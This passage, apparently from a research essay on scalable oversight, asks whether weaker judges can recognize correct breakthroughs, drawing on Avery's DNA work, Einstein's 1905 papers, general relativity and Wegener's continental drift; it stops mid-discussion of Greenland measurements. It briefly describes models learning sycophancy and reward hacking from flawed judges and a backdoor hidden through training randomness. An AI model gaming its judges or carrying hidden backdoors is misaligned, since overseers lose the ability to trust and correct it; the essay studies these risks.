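# Whether weaker overseers can recognize a correct scientific breakthrough when shown one

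## The assumption that judging is easier than discovering

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems on work their supervisors could not have done themselves. Such a supervisor, whether a person, a group or a smaller model, is a weaker overseer. Most proposals for helping weaker overseers assume an evaluation advantage, meaning that judging a finished piece of work (evaluation) takes less ability or effort than producing it (generation).

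The assumption that judging is easier than discovering matters most in research. AI companies plan to hand scientific work to models, including alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. They hope some of that work will produce a breakthrough, meaning a correct result that changes what a field believes or how it works. An overseer judging a claimed breakthrough can accept a wrong claim (a false acceptance) or turn down a correct one (a false rejection). Some of the best-qualified judges in the history of science have made false rejections, which is a reason to doubt any plan that relies on less qualified ones.

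### Where training methods rely on the advantage

Chatbot developers rarely have a rule for scoring answers, so they ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model then scores the chatbot's output during further training. This can require only a modest amount of judging. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, reports in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, used about 50,000 human comparisons. But a reward model reflects only what its judges notice, so if they all miss an error in an answer, training strengthens the behavior that produced it.

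Recursive reward modeling tries to improve human evaluation by training assistant models to help with it, for instance by looking for flaws. Developers train these assistants with reward models too. Leike says the method depends on evaluation being easier than generation. As long as that holds, a person with assistants stays ahead of a generator of similar ability, and trainers can move on to harder tasks. He expects this to continue far enough to supervise a lot of alignment research, but not indefinitely. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which model-written critiques helped people find 50 percent more flaws than they found unaided, though the model was not superhuman and the task was not hard for people.

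In iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, a judge breaks a hard question into parts, gives each part to a helper model, and combines the replies into an answer that no helper could have given alone. Developers then train a new model to produce the combined answer directly, and copies of it serve as helpers in the next round. The method requires the judge to recognize a good way of splitting the question and to tell whether the replies together answer it correctly.

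In the same year, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. The judge only needs to see which argument held up against the other side's criticism, not find the answer. A dishonest debater may try to prevent this by making the argument too convoluted to judge.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, doubts that dividing up tasks and using AI debates would help much with the hardest material. He suggests that a giant team of average online workers would struggle to evaluate new work in string theory, no matter how finely the task was divided or how many AI debates they heard. He thinks the near-term task is substantially easier, since it only requires judging alignment research at the level of the best human experts.

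### The argument from NP, and Leike's list

The clearest support for the assumption that judging is easier than discovering comes from computational complexity. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. One such problem is whether any assignment of true or false to the *n* variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. An exhaustive search would have to cover 2ⁿ assignments, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables, but checking one assignment takes a single pass through the formula. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems are quick to check but slow to solve, though nobody has proved it.

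Leike starts from this assumption and adds examples from everyday life. Spectators can tell who is ahead in a match they could never play in, and buyers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Employers can judge staff in a fraction of the time the work takes. He argues that if they couldn't, promotions and firings would be close to random, and companies that skipped evaluation would outcompete the rest. For academic research, he relies on how often conference reviewers agree.

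Most of these examples come with a test that does not depend on the judge's opinion. The rules of soccer determine who won, and a phone's owner finds out how long the battery lasts. Leike's contrasting case, nutritional supplements, fits this pattern because buyers would need a laboratory to learn what is in the bottle, and low-quality products often flood such markets. The examples are therefore good evidence that evaluation is easy when such a test is available, but weaker evidence that people can tell good from bad by looking. A crowd that can follow a match may not be able to pick out a good new tactic before any team has tried it.

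Leike himself names exceptions. Writing one's own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easy while recognizing an encrypted dog is very hard, which makes cryptography possible. Adversarial work is another exception, because someone who controls only the randomness used in training can plant a hidden backdoor in a model, and a reviewer who does not know the trick will pass the code. Leike also leaves open how much easier judging is than discovering when nobody can test the work in the world. If a program might be dangerous to run, a reviewer has to judge it by reading, and rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. He cites Rice's theorem, which proves that no general procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial behavior.

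Leike also argues that the assumption had better be true. If alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again. Some people who made correct discoveries in the past were unable to convince others.

By January 2026 Leike had moved to Anthropic and was more optimistic about alignment overall, but his *Alignment is not solved* (2026) reports disappointing results on judging. His team's scalable oversight research focused for a good part of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", which lack a crisp standard of success, and made little progress on them. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team has labels do not benefit from reasoning, so the techniques have nothing to improve. He still holds the 2022 principle but relies on it less. Much of his case now rests on areas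 where researchers have made progress measurable. In weak-to-strong generalization, for example, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, and the score is the share of the performance gap between them that the method recovers.

That leaves research taste, the sense of which ideas deserve pursuit. Leike suggests working around it by letting models try many things, filtering the findings, and having models replicate the most interesting ones. He adds that his team spends very little time on decisions of taste. Even if that is true, it may understate their importance, since a group can choose a problem in an afternoon and then spend months on it. In a post on X that April, Leike (2026) said that most alignment research is not very crisp and that evaluating it requires research taste.

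Progress has been faster where results can be measured. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that automated researchers, working on ten alignment failures for which benchmarks exist, produced methods that outperformed ideas from experienced human researchers. Performance was the share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score that a method closed. Nobody has to recognize a good idea on sight in such a setting, because people can test the ideas and rank them by score.

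### A program that halts

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the argument from NP proves much less than its users suppose. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so if P and NP differ, that means only that checking is easier than solving among problems where checking is easy. He gives an example outside NP where checking is harder than generating. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one line that prints a word, but no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

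The natural reply is that overseers never face the general problem, because they judge one particular program or plan and may refuse any they cannot follow. This works when many acceptable products exist. A customer who asks for a program that halts, and receives one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, can ask for a plainer one. Refusal helps less with a breakthrough, because there may be only one known proof or body of evidence, in whatever form its discoverer found it.

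A more technical reply is that P and NP classify problems and leave the format of a proof open. If some method generates answers, a checker can ignore the submitted proof and run the method instead, so for a fixed problem checking never has to take more computation than generating. This is correct, but it doesn't help a weaker overseer, who by definition cannot run the method.

Wentworth argued that verification is difficult because the verifier must be right about every input while an adversary chooses the input. He suggested that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers do not have to catch everything. If missing an error carried a death sentence, he said, almost nobody would feel competent to review. A respondent answered that nobody would write papers on similar terms either, and that delegating work requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. The respondent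 also argued that flaws are usually easy to confirm once someone points them out, and cited contests for code with concealed malicious behavior, where lay readers soon see the trick when they know where to look. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice the cases they cannot verify, so their not having seen many is weak evidence that few exist.

Christiano holds the strongest version of the opposing view. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, he says of research and development that "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He bases the claim on practical experience, and says the list it appears in is mostly stated without argument. He makes a weaker claim about alignment research, which he places somewhere between mathematics, where recognizing good work is far easier than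 generating it, and fields that rest on complicated judgments, where the gap is small.

Wentworth attributes this variation to whether a field has robust formulations of its central concepts. He argues that mathematics, physics and computer science are easy to evaluate because they have such formulations, and that evaluation becomes hard even within physics where one is missing. Alignment research does not have them yet. Christiano rejects this explanation because, he says, people in all three fields can recognize a robust formulation much more easily than they can produce one.

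Wentworth and Christiano disagree partly about history. Wentworth's view implies that judges do worst when the breakthrough is itself the missing formulation, while Christiano's implies that competent scientists should generally have recognized new formulations when someone showed them.

### Easier, and still not good enough

Christiano also insists that "recognition is not trivial" is a different claim from "recognition is as hard as generation". The distinction is fair, but it limits his own argument too. Judging can take less effort than generating and still often go wrong. Suppose that 10 proposals out of 1,000 are sound, and that a judge who spends a hundredth of the effort that went into the proposals classifies 90 percent of each kind correctly. The judge accepts 9 sound proposals and 99 unsound ones, so only one accepted proposal in twelve is sound. Training on such verdicts can make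 matters worse, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly approves. Carlsmith lists the forms this can take: sycophancy, in which the output plays to the judge's biases; reward hacking, in which the model cheats the test; and cluelessness, in which the judge has no idea what to think.

A quick verdict may also depend on much earlier work. Cryptographers can assess a new cipher far faster than they once could. One skeptic guesses that designing AES, the standard cipher, took about a tenth of the effort the field had already spent learning which attacks a good cipher must withstand. Nobody has yet proved AES secure. A field faced with an unfamiliar kind of idea has not done that earlier work.

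A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that a reader can usually check a model's claim that a paper lacks a particular key concept, but has no comparable way to check a claim that nothing is missing. A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* worries that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, whereas a field staffed by closely related models would tend to make the same mistake everywhere.

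### Correct claims that judges turned down

In "Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery" (*Science*, 1961), the sociologist Bernard Barber complained that resistance from scientists themselves had received less scrutiny than resistance from religious and ideological sources. He examined causes such as the theories scientists already held, their preferences about method and the professional standing of whoever made the claim. In an older example, the Royal Society turned away Edward Jenner's manuscript on vaccination because it conflicted with established knowledge and was "incredible", as Barquet and Domingo recount in a 1997 history of smallpox in *Annals of Internal Medicine*.

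Thomas Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, gave a deeper explanation for why scientists resist new theories. Scientists ordinarily work within a paradigm, a shared stock of theories, methods and model solutions that supplies their standards for judging new work. A revolution replaces the paradigm and some of those standards, including which problems are worth solving and what counts as solving one. Judges may therefore apply the old standards correctly and still reject the better theory. Giving them more time and more helpers does little if the helpers share those standards.

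In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery*, the molecular geneticist Gunther Stent (1972) wanted a criterion for premature discoveries that did not depend on hindsight. He called a discovery premature if no chain of simple logical steps connects its implications to canonical knowledge, meaning what the field generally accepts. His main case is the work of Oswald Avery and two colleagues, who showed in 1944 that DNA from one strain of pneumococcus could change the heredity of another. Geneticists knew the result and, by Stent's account, did not mistrust it, but they could not do much with it. At a 1950 symposium for the fiftieth anniversary of genetics, only one of the 20 essayists made more than a passing reference to Avery.

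Avery's result was hard to accept because scientists widely believed that DNA repeated the same four units in a regular sequence, and a molecule as repetitive as starch could hardly carry hereditary information. Erwin Chargaff then showed that the proportions of the four units differ from one biological source to another. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that when a virus infects a bacterium, at least 80 percent of the viral DNA enters the cell and at least 80 percent of the protein stays outside. Scientific opinion changed within months, eight years after Avery's paper.

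Ernest Hook (2021), in *Scientific Dissent*, describes more of a dispute over Avery's claim that DNA was the active substance in his extract. Protein chemists, including an eminent colleague of Avery's, argued that a trace of protein might be causing the effect. There was good evidence against them, since enzymes that destroy protein left the effect intact, and later work showed that an enzyme that destroys DNA abolished it. But most geneticists studied higher organisms and had no biochemical expertise, so they could not evaluate the criticism and neither accepted nor rejected the claim. They were weaker overseers in chemistry, listening to experts who disagreed.

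Hook does not blame scientists who reject discoveries that later prove correct, and Stent cites the chemist Michael Polanyi, who defended the rejection of his own theory. Between 1914 and 1916 Polanyi published a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces. He had strong experimental evidence, but the leading authorities thought the theory ridiculous because physicists had just discovered the role of electrical forces in matter and his assumptions seemed to contradict it. A theory of molecular forces that could accommodate his results arrived only in the 1930s. Polanyi nevertheless held that the rejection was unavoidable. He argued that a scientific community has to presume that evidence against its shared view is invalid, or cranks will overrun it, and that it will lose some good work as a result. Hook illustrates the harm of the opposite error, accepting a false claim, with South Africa,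 where the government followed the biologist Peter Duesberg's denial that HIV causes AIDS and more than 300,000 people died avoidable deaths.

Stent's criterion measures distance from accepted knowledge, and false claims can be just as distant as true ones. His example of a premature claim from his own day was the report that extracts from trained animals could transfer memories to untrained ones. Other experimenters had trouble repeating the result, and Stent acknowledged that it might not be true. A judge who dismissed every premature claim might be right nearly every time but would still have rejected Avery's correct one. It is hard to say how often such a judge would be right, because people remember outsiders who were vindicated much better than those who were not.

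### What a judge may have to decide, and with what help

Avery's readers were partly answering different questions. The protein chemists asked whether the experiment supported the conclusion. Whether DNA really is the hereditary material was a separate question, which evidence from elsewhere could also settle. A careful reader might also have asked whether the group had shown as much as people announced on its behalf, since the experiment was on one kind of bacterium and the announced claim was about all life. The geneticists, who could not see what to do next, were stuck on whether the result mattered. A judge can get one of these questions right and another wrong, because a claim can be true even if the argument for it is bad, and a valid proof can establish less than what people announce.

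How hard each question is depends on how answers can be checked, and Carlsmith sorts research on this basis. Some research has empirical feedback, which ranges from a single number that should go up to the looser cycle of experiment and interpretation in biology or physics. Some has formal methods, as in mathematics, where people have historically done decently at deciding whether a proof is correct, even without a computer. Carlsmith calls research with neither "conceptual research", and his examples are philosophy, futurism and certain kinds of political debate. People in these fields rely on thinking and arguing, and no later result shows them whether they were right. He thinks humans have a good record in the sciences and a pretty weak one in conceptual research, in which he includes part of alignment research.

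Carlsmith classifies research as conceptual based on how others can evaluate it, whatever kind of thinking went into it. Relativity was a major conceptual advance, but he does not count it as conceptual research, because physicists could test it with predictions and mathematics. A commenter on the essay thought this was too optimistic. He had found two figures for how long neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed, roughly 1 and 10 milliseconds, both apparently repeatable. He thought one experiment had actually measured how long the molecules take to clear the gap between cells. Repeating either experiment would not have revealed this; somebody had to think of it. Carlsmith replied that experiments can test the idea once somebody has thought of it.

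| Question | With formal methods | With empirical feedback | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the argument valid? | A reader or a computer checks each step | Other groups repeat the experiment and test rival explanations | Critics look for flaws and may miss them |
| Is the claim true? | It is, if the proof is valid and the axioms hold | Independent experiments accumulate | Judges form an opinion |
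| Is it what was announced? | A person compares the theorem with the announcement | A person asks what the instrument really measured | A person compares the argument with its summary |
| Does it matter? | Experts judge, and later use shows | Experts judge, and later use shows | Experts judge, and may never agree |

Formal and empirical checks help most with validity and truth, but someone has to think a check is worth making. Stent noted that few neurophysiologists had tested the memory-transfer reports, even though a confirmed result would have been very important, because they could not see how it would connect with anything they knew. The only external check on a result's importance is whether other researchers later build on it. In Avery's case that took eight years, which is too long for a judge who has to score a model's answer during training.

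## Einstein in 1905: relativity accepted, light quanta refused

In 1905 Albert Einstein, then a patent examiner in Bern, published two papers in the same volume of the *Annalen der Physik*. One proposed the theory now called special relativity, and the other that light consists of packets of energy, or light quanta. Several of Germany's leading physicists took up relativity within a few years, but most physicists rejected light quanta for almost two decades. The two papers had the same author, year and journal, and many of the same judges, so the ideas and the evidence for them must explain most of the difference in reception.

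### What each paper asked physicists to give up

Most physicists in 1905 thought that light waves travel through an invisible medium, the ether, as sound travels through air. In *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*, Einstein (1905) started instead from the postulates that the laws of physics are the same for all observers moving at constant velocity and that light in empty space always has the same speed, however its source moves. These postulates imply that observers in relative motion can disagree about whether two distant events happened at the same time. Readers had to give up a single universal time, but they no longer needed the ether and could keep Maxwell's equations, the standard theory of electricity, magnetism and light. Few calculations changed, because Einstein's formulas matched ones that Hendrik Lorentz had already derived from the ether theory.

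The light-quantum paper conflicted with Maxwell's theory itself, in which the energy of a light wave spreads continuously over an ever larger volume. In *On a Heuristic Point of View*, Einstein (1905) proposed that the energy stays in a finite number of quanta, each located at a point. These quanta never divide, and matter absorbs or emits them only whole. In modern notation, each quantum has energy *hν*, where *ν* is the frequency of the light and *h* is a constant that Max Planck introduced in 1900 to explain the radiation from hot bodies.

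Einstein's main argument was statistical. Suppose light of total energy *E* fills a box of volume *V₀*. From a radiation law that held well for high frequencies and low densities, he calculated the probability that all the energy happens to be in a smaller part *V* at some instant:

(*V*/*V₀*)^(*E*/*hν*)

For *n* gas molecules moving independently, the probability is (*V*/*V₀*)^*n*. In this respect the light behaves as if it were *E*/*hν* independent particles.

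Einstein still thought the wave theory would probably never be replaced for purely optical phenomena, because optical instruments record averages over time. But he could not say how a stream of quanta would produce those averages. In a letter that year to his friend Conrad Habicht (*Einstein's Collected Papers Vol. 5*), he called the light paper "very revolutionary" and described relativity more mildly, as a modification of the theory of space and time.

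### Planck's two verdicts

Planck was Germany's most respected theoretical physicist and better placed than almost anyone to judge both papers. He lectured on relativity in Berlin in the autumn of 1905 and published his own work on it the next year. When Walter Kaufmann announced that his measurements of fast electrons contradicted the theory, Planck reanalyzed the data and argued that they did not settle the question. But the historian of physics Gerald Holton (1966) describes the scientific community's "rather hostile early response" to Einstein's approach.

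Planck never accepted light quanta as he had relativity. He thought the constant *h* had to do with how matter emits and absorbs radiation, and that light in empty space obeyed Maxwell's equations. In June 1913 he, Walther Nernst, Heinrich Rubens and Emil Warburg proposed Einstein for membership of the Prussian Academy of Sciences. In their letter (Planck, Nernst and colleagues, 1913), they praised the new conception of time as revolutionary for all of physics, while conceding that its applications were still at the limit of what anyone could measure. They added that Einstein might sometimes have overshot the target, as with light quanta, and asked the Academy not to hold this against him too much, since nobody can introduce real innovations without taking risks. The Academy's scientific section voted for him by 21 to 1.

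Einstein was just as critical of Planck. *Too Much Speculation* (Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, 2010) quotes him as saying, at about the same time, that Planck's attempts to derive the radiation formula without light quanta needed so many hypotheses that they seemed almost worthless.

### The evidence for waves

The main objection to light quanta was interference. When light from one source passes through two narrow slits, a screen behind them shows alternating bright and dark bands. At a dark band, each slit alone would deliver light, yet the two together deliver none. The wave theory explains this because the crest of one wave can cancel the trough of another, but two packets of energy arriving at the same point should deliver twice the energy of one.

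In 1909 the British physicist G. I. Taylor photographed the diffraction pattern around a needle in light so faint that one exposure took about three months, and the pattern was as sharp as in bright light. This counted against the idea that crowds of quanta arrange themselves into bands. Lorentz objected that a single quantum would have to be very large. Light still interferes when one beam has traveled most of a meter farther than the other, so a quantum would have to be about that long. It would also have to be as wide as a telescope's lens, because wider lenses give sharper images, yet the eye can take in light through a pupil much smaller than that.

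These objections rested on a century of precise optics, while Einstein's evidence came mostly from radiation theory and a few effects that experimenters had barely measured.

### Testing the photoelectric equation

One of those effects was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Philipp Lenard had found that brighter light ejects more electrons but does not make them faster. If each electron absorbs one quantum, this is what should happen, and the maximum energy of an escaping electron is

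*E*ₘₐₓ = *hν* − *P*

where *P* is the work needed to get out of the metal. Einstein tried a number. For light at the ultraviolet end of the solar spectrum *ν* is 1.03 × 10¹⁵ per second, which makes *hν* about 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Setting *P* to zero for a rough estimate, an electron with that energy can climb against 4.3 volts. Lenard's results were of the same order of magnitude. Einstein also made a much sharper prediction, that a graph of the voltage needed to stop the electrons against the frequency of the light would be a straight line with the same slope for every metal.

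For years experiments could not settle whether the electrons' energy rose linearly with frequency, as Einstein had predicted. In 1907 one experimenter concluded that their speed, not their energy, rose in proportion to frequency, but another showed that the data fitted Einstein's line equally well because they covered such a narrow range of wavelengths. Later experiments on eight metals gave values of *h* between 3.55 and 5.85 × 10⁻²⁷ erg-seconds, compared with Planck's 6.55. The best-known prediction of Einstein's hypothesis was therefore still in doubt when the four signatories judged it in 1913.

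Robert Millikan at the University of Chicago removed that doubt. He mounted cylinders of sodium, potassium and lithium on a wheel in a vacuum and used a magnetically controlled knife to shave each one down to clean metal. He lit the fresh surface with one wavelength at a time and measured the voltage that just stopped the electrons. Millikan (1916), in *A Direct Photoelectric Determination of Planck's "h"*, reported that the sodium points lay within about a hundredth of a volt of a straight line. Its slope gave *h* as 6.57 × 10⁻²⁷ erg-seconds, about 1 percent below today's value. He checked five relationships in Einstein's equation, most of which nobody had tested carefully before, and all five held.

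Millikan still rejected the hypothesis that had led Einstein to the equation. He called it "reckless" because it contradicted both the accepted idea of an electromagnetic wave and the facts of interference, and he judged the theory "wholly untenable". He also believed, wrongly, that Einstein had given it up. Yet he described the strongest objection to the wave picture himself. If light were only a wave, a candle three meters away would deliver so little energy to an area the size of an atom that an electron would need at least 10,000 seconds, nearly three hours, to collect enough to escape. But electrons come out as soon as the light goes on. Millikan acknowledged that light quanta would explain this, but he preferred to suppose that some electrons already had nearly enough energy to escape and that the light supplied only the rest.

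According to *Early Work on Quantum Hypothesis*, an editorial essay in Einstein's collected papers, Millikan's measurements convinced almost all physicists that Einstein's photoelectric equation was correct, but did not bring wide acceptance of light quanta. Physicists generally continued to support other explanations for years, especially the "triggering hypothesis", in which light merely releases energy the electron already has.

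Holton (2000), in *Millikan's struggle with theory*, treats Millikan's experiment as evidence against the view that scientists usually arrange their results to suit their beliefs. Millikan said in 1912 that a particle theory of light was "quite unthinkable", but he later produced the best evidence for its main equation. A judge who is wrong about a hypothesis can still test it fairly if the hypothesis makes a sharp enough prediction.

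The Nobel committee also separated Einstein's equation from his hypothesis. He received the 1921 prize in 1922, for his services to theoretical physics and "especially for his discovery of the law of the photoelectric effect". The citation mentions neither light quanta nor relativity, so even relativity, which Planck had accepted, did not satisfy every panel of experts. Millikan said in his 1924 Nobel address that localized light quanta were still far from established. But in his 1950 autobiography he wrote that he had thought at the time that his data proved them irrefutably. Relying on scientists' memories would therefore undercount the correct ideas they had rejected.

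### Compton's result and the last defense of waves

The American physicist Arthur Compton changed most minds in 1923 by scattering X-rays from graphite. In the classical wave theory, an X-ray shakes an electron at its own frequency and the electron sends out new waves at that same frequency. Compton found that some of the scattered X-rays had a longer wavelength, and that the increase depended on the angle of scattering. He explained this by treating each event as a collision between two particles. A quantum with energy *hν* and momentum *hν*/*c* strikes an electron of mass *m*, loses some energy to it and leaves at an angle *θ*. Conservation of energy and momentum then gives the increase in wavelength:

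*λ′* − *λ* = (*h*/*mc*)(1 − cos *θ*)

At 90 degrees the predicted increase in wavelength is 0.024 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter), whatever the original wavelength, and Compton's measurements agreed closely. The triggering hypothesis could not explain this result, because the wavelength of the X-rays themselves had changed by the amount expected if they carried momentum like particles.

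Niels Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater still found a way to keep continuous waves. In 1924 they proposed that energy and momentum are conserved only on average over many events, not in each one. This was a major concession, but the proposal could be tested. If Compton was right, every collision would produce a scattered X-ray and a recoiling electron at the same time and at matching angles, while under their proposal the two would not regularly appear together.

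Two experiments settled the question in 1925. In Berlin, Walther Bothe and Hans Geiger found with a pair of electrical counters that the electrons and the scattered X-rays arrived together far more often than chance would allow. Compton and Alfred Simon photographed the tracks in a cloud chamber and found the angles that conservation requires. Bohr then abandoned the proposal. He and his colleagues had been willing to give up strict conservation of energy, one of the most secure principles in physics, before they would accept light quanta. But they had also made testable predictions, which allowed other physicists to refute the proposal within about a year.

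### Was the refusal reasonable?

Relativity appealed to Planck because it derived trusted equations from two simple principles, and he could follow each step. The amount of supporting data does not explain why he accepted it and refused light quanta. In 1906 relativity had almost no experimental advantage over Lorentz's ether theory, and Kaufmann's results seemed to count against it. Light quanta explained a few puzzling effects but contradicted the best-confirmed facts in optics. They were premature in Stent's sense because nobody could connect them to those facts. In Kuhn's terms, they failed the existing standards for a good theory of light, which relativity met.

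Much of the refusal was reasonable, even in hindsight. Physicists could not reconcile quanta with interference until they had quantum mechanics in the later 1920s, and the photon of modern physics is not the tiny localized object that Einstein described in 1905. Millikan was also right that confirming an equation does not prove the hypothesis behind it. In 1969 Willis Lamb and Marlan Scully derived the photoelectric equation while treating light as a classical wave and only the atoms as quantum systems. The textbook story that the photoelectric effect proved photons exist therefore overstates what Millikan's experiment showed.

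The 1913 signatories nevertheless went beyond their evidence when they counted light quanta as a probable mistake. Both light quanta and the wave theory conflicted with known facts, so the evidence supported suspending judgment. Einstein had shown in 1905 that the accepted theories of light and electrons together imply infinite radiation energy in a closed cavity, and nobody had a convincing classical explanation of how light could free electrons without delay.

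Their mistake did little harm because they were choosing a colleague on his whole record and treated failed speculations as a normal part of original work. Nobody had blocked the paper's publication or stopped Millikan from spending ten years testing it. A training process that scored each idea separately would leave less room for this tolerance. If Planck's opinion in 1913 had been used as a reward, it would have taught a model to propose fewer ideas like the light quantum.

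### General relativity, a leap with few data

The Academy letter also mentions a third idea, a new theory of gravitation, which the signatories declined to judge. They wrote that Einstein was working on it intensively and that only the future would tell with what success. He completed it in November 1915 as general relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time.

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind uses this theory to argue that today's language models cannot make the most original kind of discovery. He distinguishes induction, which finds a general rule in many observations, from deduction, which works out what follows from a rule, and abduction, which invents a new explanation for something surprising. He thinks language models are good at induction and are quickly mastering deduction. He says a model given Einstein's physical assumptions could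 plausibly derive general relativity, but he doesn't think it could come up with those assumptions itself.

Zahavy's reason is that Einstein had little data to learn from. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall alike, and Newton's law of gravity predicted almost everything astronomers could measure. The one known anomaly was a slow turning of Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to reduce. Einstein started from a conflict between theories, since Newton's gravity acts instantly at a distance and electromagnetism works through fields. He also started by imagining that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. Zahavy concludes that machines would need simulated physical worlds to have comparable insights.

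That conclusion is much less well supported than the history. Zahavy offers no experiment, and one case cannot show what a whole class of systems is unable to do. He concedes that a model might notice the conflict between the theories on its own. He also plays down the role of Mercury's orbit, although by his own account Einstein knew in 1915 that his earlier equations failed to explain it and was thrilled when the new ones did.

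The shortage of data also affects judges. Anyone who evaluated Einstein's idea in 1912 by its fit to observations would have found no reason to prefer it to Newton's theory, and a good deal of extra mathematics. The hypothetical planet Vulcan would have looked like a better explanation of Mercury's orbit, because it was simpler and the same reasoning had led astronomers to Neptune in 1846. Judges could still ask whether Einstein's idea resolved a real conflict and whether its consequences were consistent, but many wrong ideas would also pass those tests.

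Even Einstein at first rejected equations for gravity that were very close to his final ones. He and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann arrived at them in 1912 and 1913 and checked whether they reduced to Newton's law where gravity is weak and unchanging. This was the right test, but they made a mistaken assumption about what such a field looks like, concluded that the equations failed, and spent two years on a worse theory. Einstein had also predicted, in 1911, only half the correct bending of starlight near the Sun. A German expedition set out to measure the bending during the eclipse of August 1914, but the outbreak of war stopped it. An accurate measurement would have contradicted his prediction, and other judges could easily have concluded that the whole approach was wrong.

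Once a theory is complete, a judge has an advantage because working out its predictions is easier than inventing it. General relativity took years to reach that stage. Einstein had his first insight in 1907 but could not explain Mercury's orbit until 1915, and Arthur Eddington's eclipse measurements of starlight came in 1919. An overseer who had to approve or reject the project before 1915 would have had to rely on the same kind of judgment that led Planck to accept relativity and refuse light quanta.

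## Continental drift: a true claim with a flawed argument

In January 1912, while Einstein was still looking for the equations of general relativity, the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener told a meeting of geologists in Frankfurt that today's continents are pieces of one ancient landmass. He proposed that it broke up and the pieces moved apart, opening the Atlantic and Indian oceans. Wegener had plenty of data for his theory, whereas Einstein started from very little. Wegener was 31 and had been reading geology seriously for about four months. He expanded the talk into a book, *The Origin of Continents and Oceans* (1915), and revised it three times before he died in Greenland in 1930.

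The continents move, and some have traveled thousands of kilometers. But Wegener supported this claim with both good and bad arguments, and many of the critics who exposed the bad ones also dismissed the claim.

### The evidence that held up

Most geologists in 1912 believed that continents and ocean basins had always been roughly where they are now. To explain related fossils on opposite sides of an ocean, they usually supposed that a land bridge had once joined the two shores and later sunk. Wegener argued that a land bridge could not have sunk to the ocean floor, because continents are made of lighter rock than the material beneath them and float on it, a principle called isostasy. He concluded that the continents had once been joined and had moved apart. In a passage that Scientific American translates, he asked why scientists should "delay in throwing the old concept overboard" if so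 much geological data now made sense.

Wegener got the idea from an atlas in which the coast of Brazil seemed to fit into the coast of West Africa. The fit was even better along the submerged edges of the continents. *Continental Drift* (O'Hara, 2018) recounts that the rocks matched too. Mountains that reach the coast in South Africa continue south of Buenos Aires, and very old rocks in Brazil resemble those of West Africa. Wegener compared the two shores to pieces of a torn newspaper whose edges fit and whose lines of print continue across the tear. The fossil plant *Glossopteris* was identical on all the southern continents and in India. Wegener argued that a long land bridge would have crossed several climate zones, so the plants at its two ends should have differed.

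His best argument came from ancient climates. Roughly 300 million years ago, glaciers left rubble and scratched bedrock in South America, southern Africa, India and Australia. If the continents had been in their present positions, ice would have covered most of the Southern Hemisphere and reached into India, while the rest of the Northern Hemisphere had almost none. Wegener's reconstruction brought these ice sheets together around the South Pole, in an area no larger than the ice covered in the most recent ice ages. Critics pointed to what looked like a glacial deposit of the same age near Boston, which would have been on Wegener's equator. He and his father-in-law, the climatologist Wladimir Köppen, questioned its age and whether ice had formed it. Geologists have since assigned it to a much earlier period.

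The South African geologist Alexander du Toit went to South America in 1923 to test the matches across the Atlantic. Reginald Daly, a Harvard geologist who favored drift, had lobbied the Carnegie Institution of Washington to pay for the trip. Du Toit compared South American rocks with the African ones he knew and found strong support for Wegener.

### Wrong dates, a misleading measurement and forces too weak

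Wegener made the Atlantic far too young. The table converts the periods into years on today's geological timescale.

| Part of the ocean | When Wegener thought it opened | When geologists now think it opened |
|---|---|---|
| South Atlantic | Paleogene (66 to 23 million years ago) | Early Cretaceous (about 145 to 100 million years ago) |
| North Atlantic | Neogene (23 to 2.6 million years ago) | Jurassic (about 201 to 145 million years ago) |
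| Between Greenland and northwestern Europe | Quaternary (the last 2.6 million years) | Eocene (56 to 34 million years ago) |

Wegener based the last date on two pieces of evidence. Ridges of glacial debris in Europe and North America seemed to line up, and mammoths had lived in central Europe, which suggested a dry climate with no ocean nearby. But if Greenland had separated so recently, it had to be moving fast. He estimated about 2 meters a year, at least 100 times the real rate.

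Wegener thought expeditions to Greenland might already have detected this movement, because their longitude measurements differed. Finding longitude means comparing local time with the time at a reference point such as Greenwich. At 75 degrees north, a timing error of one second shifts the result by about 120 meters. That is 60 years of movement at his rate, and about 6,000 years at the actual rate.

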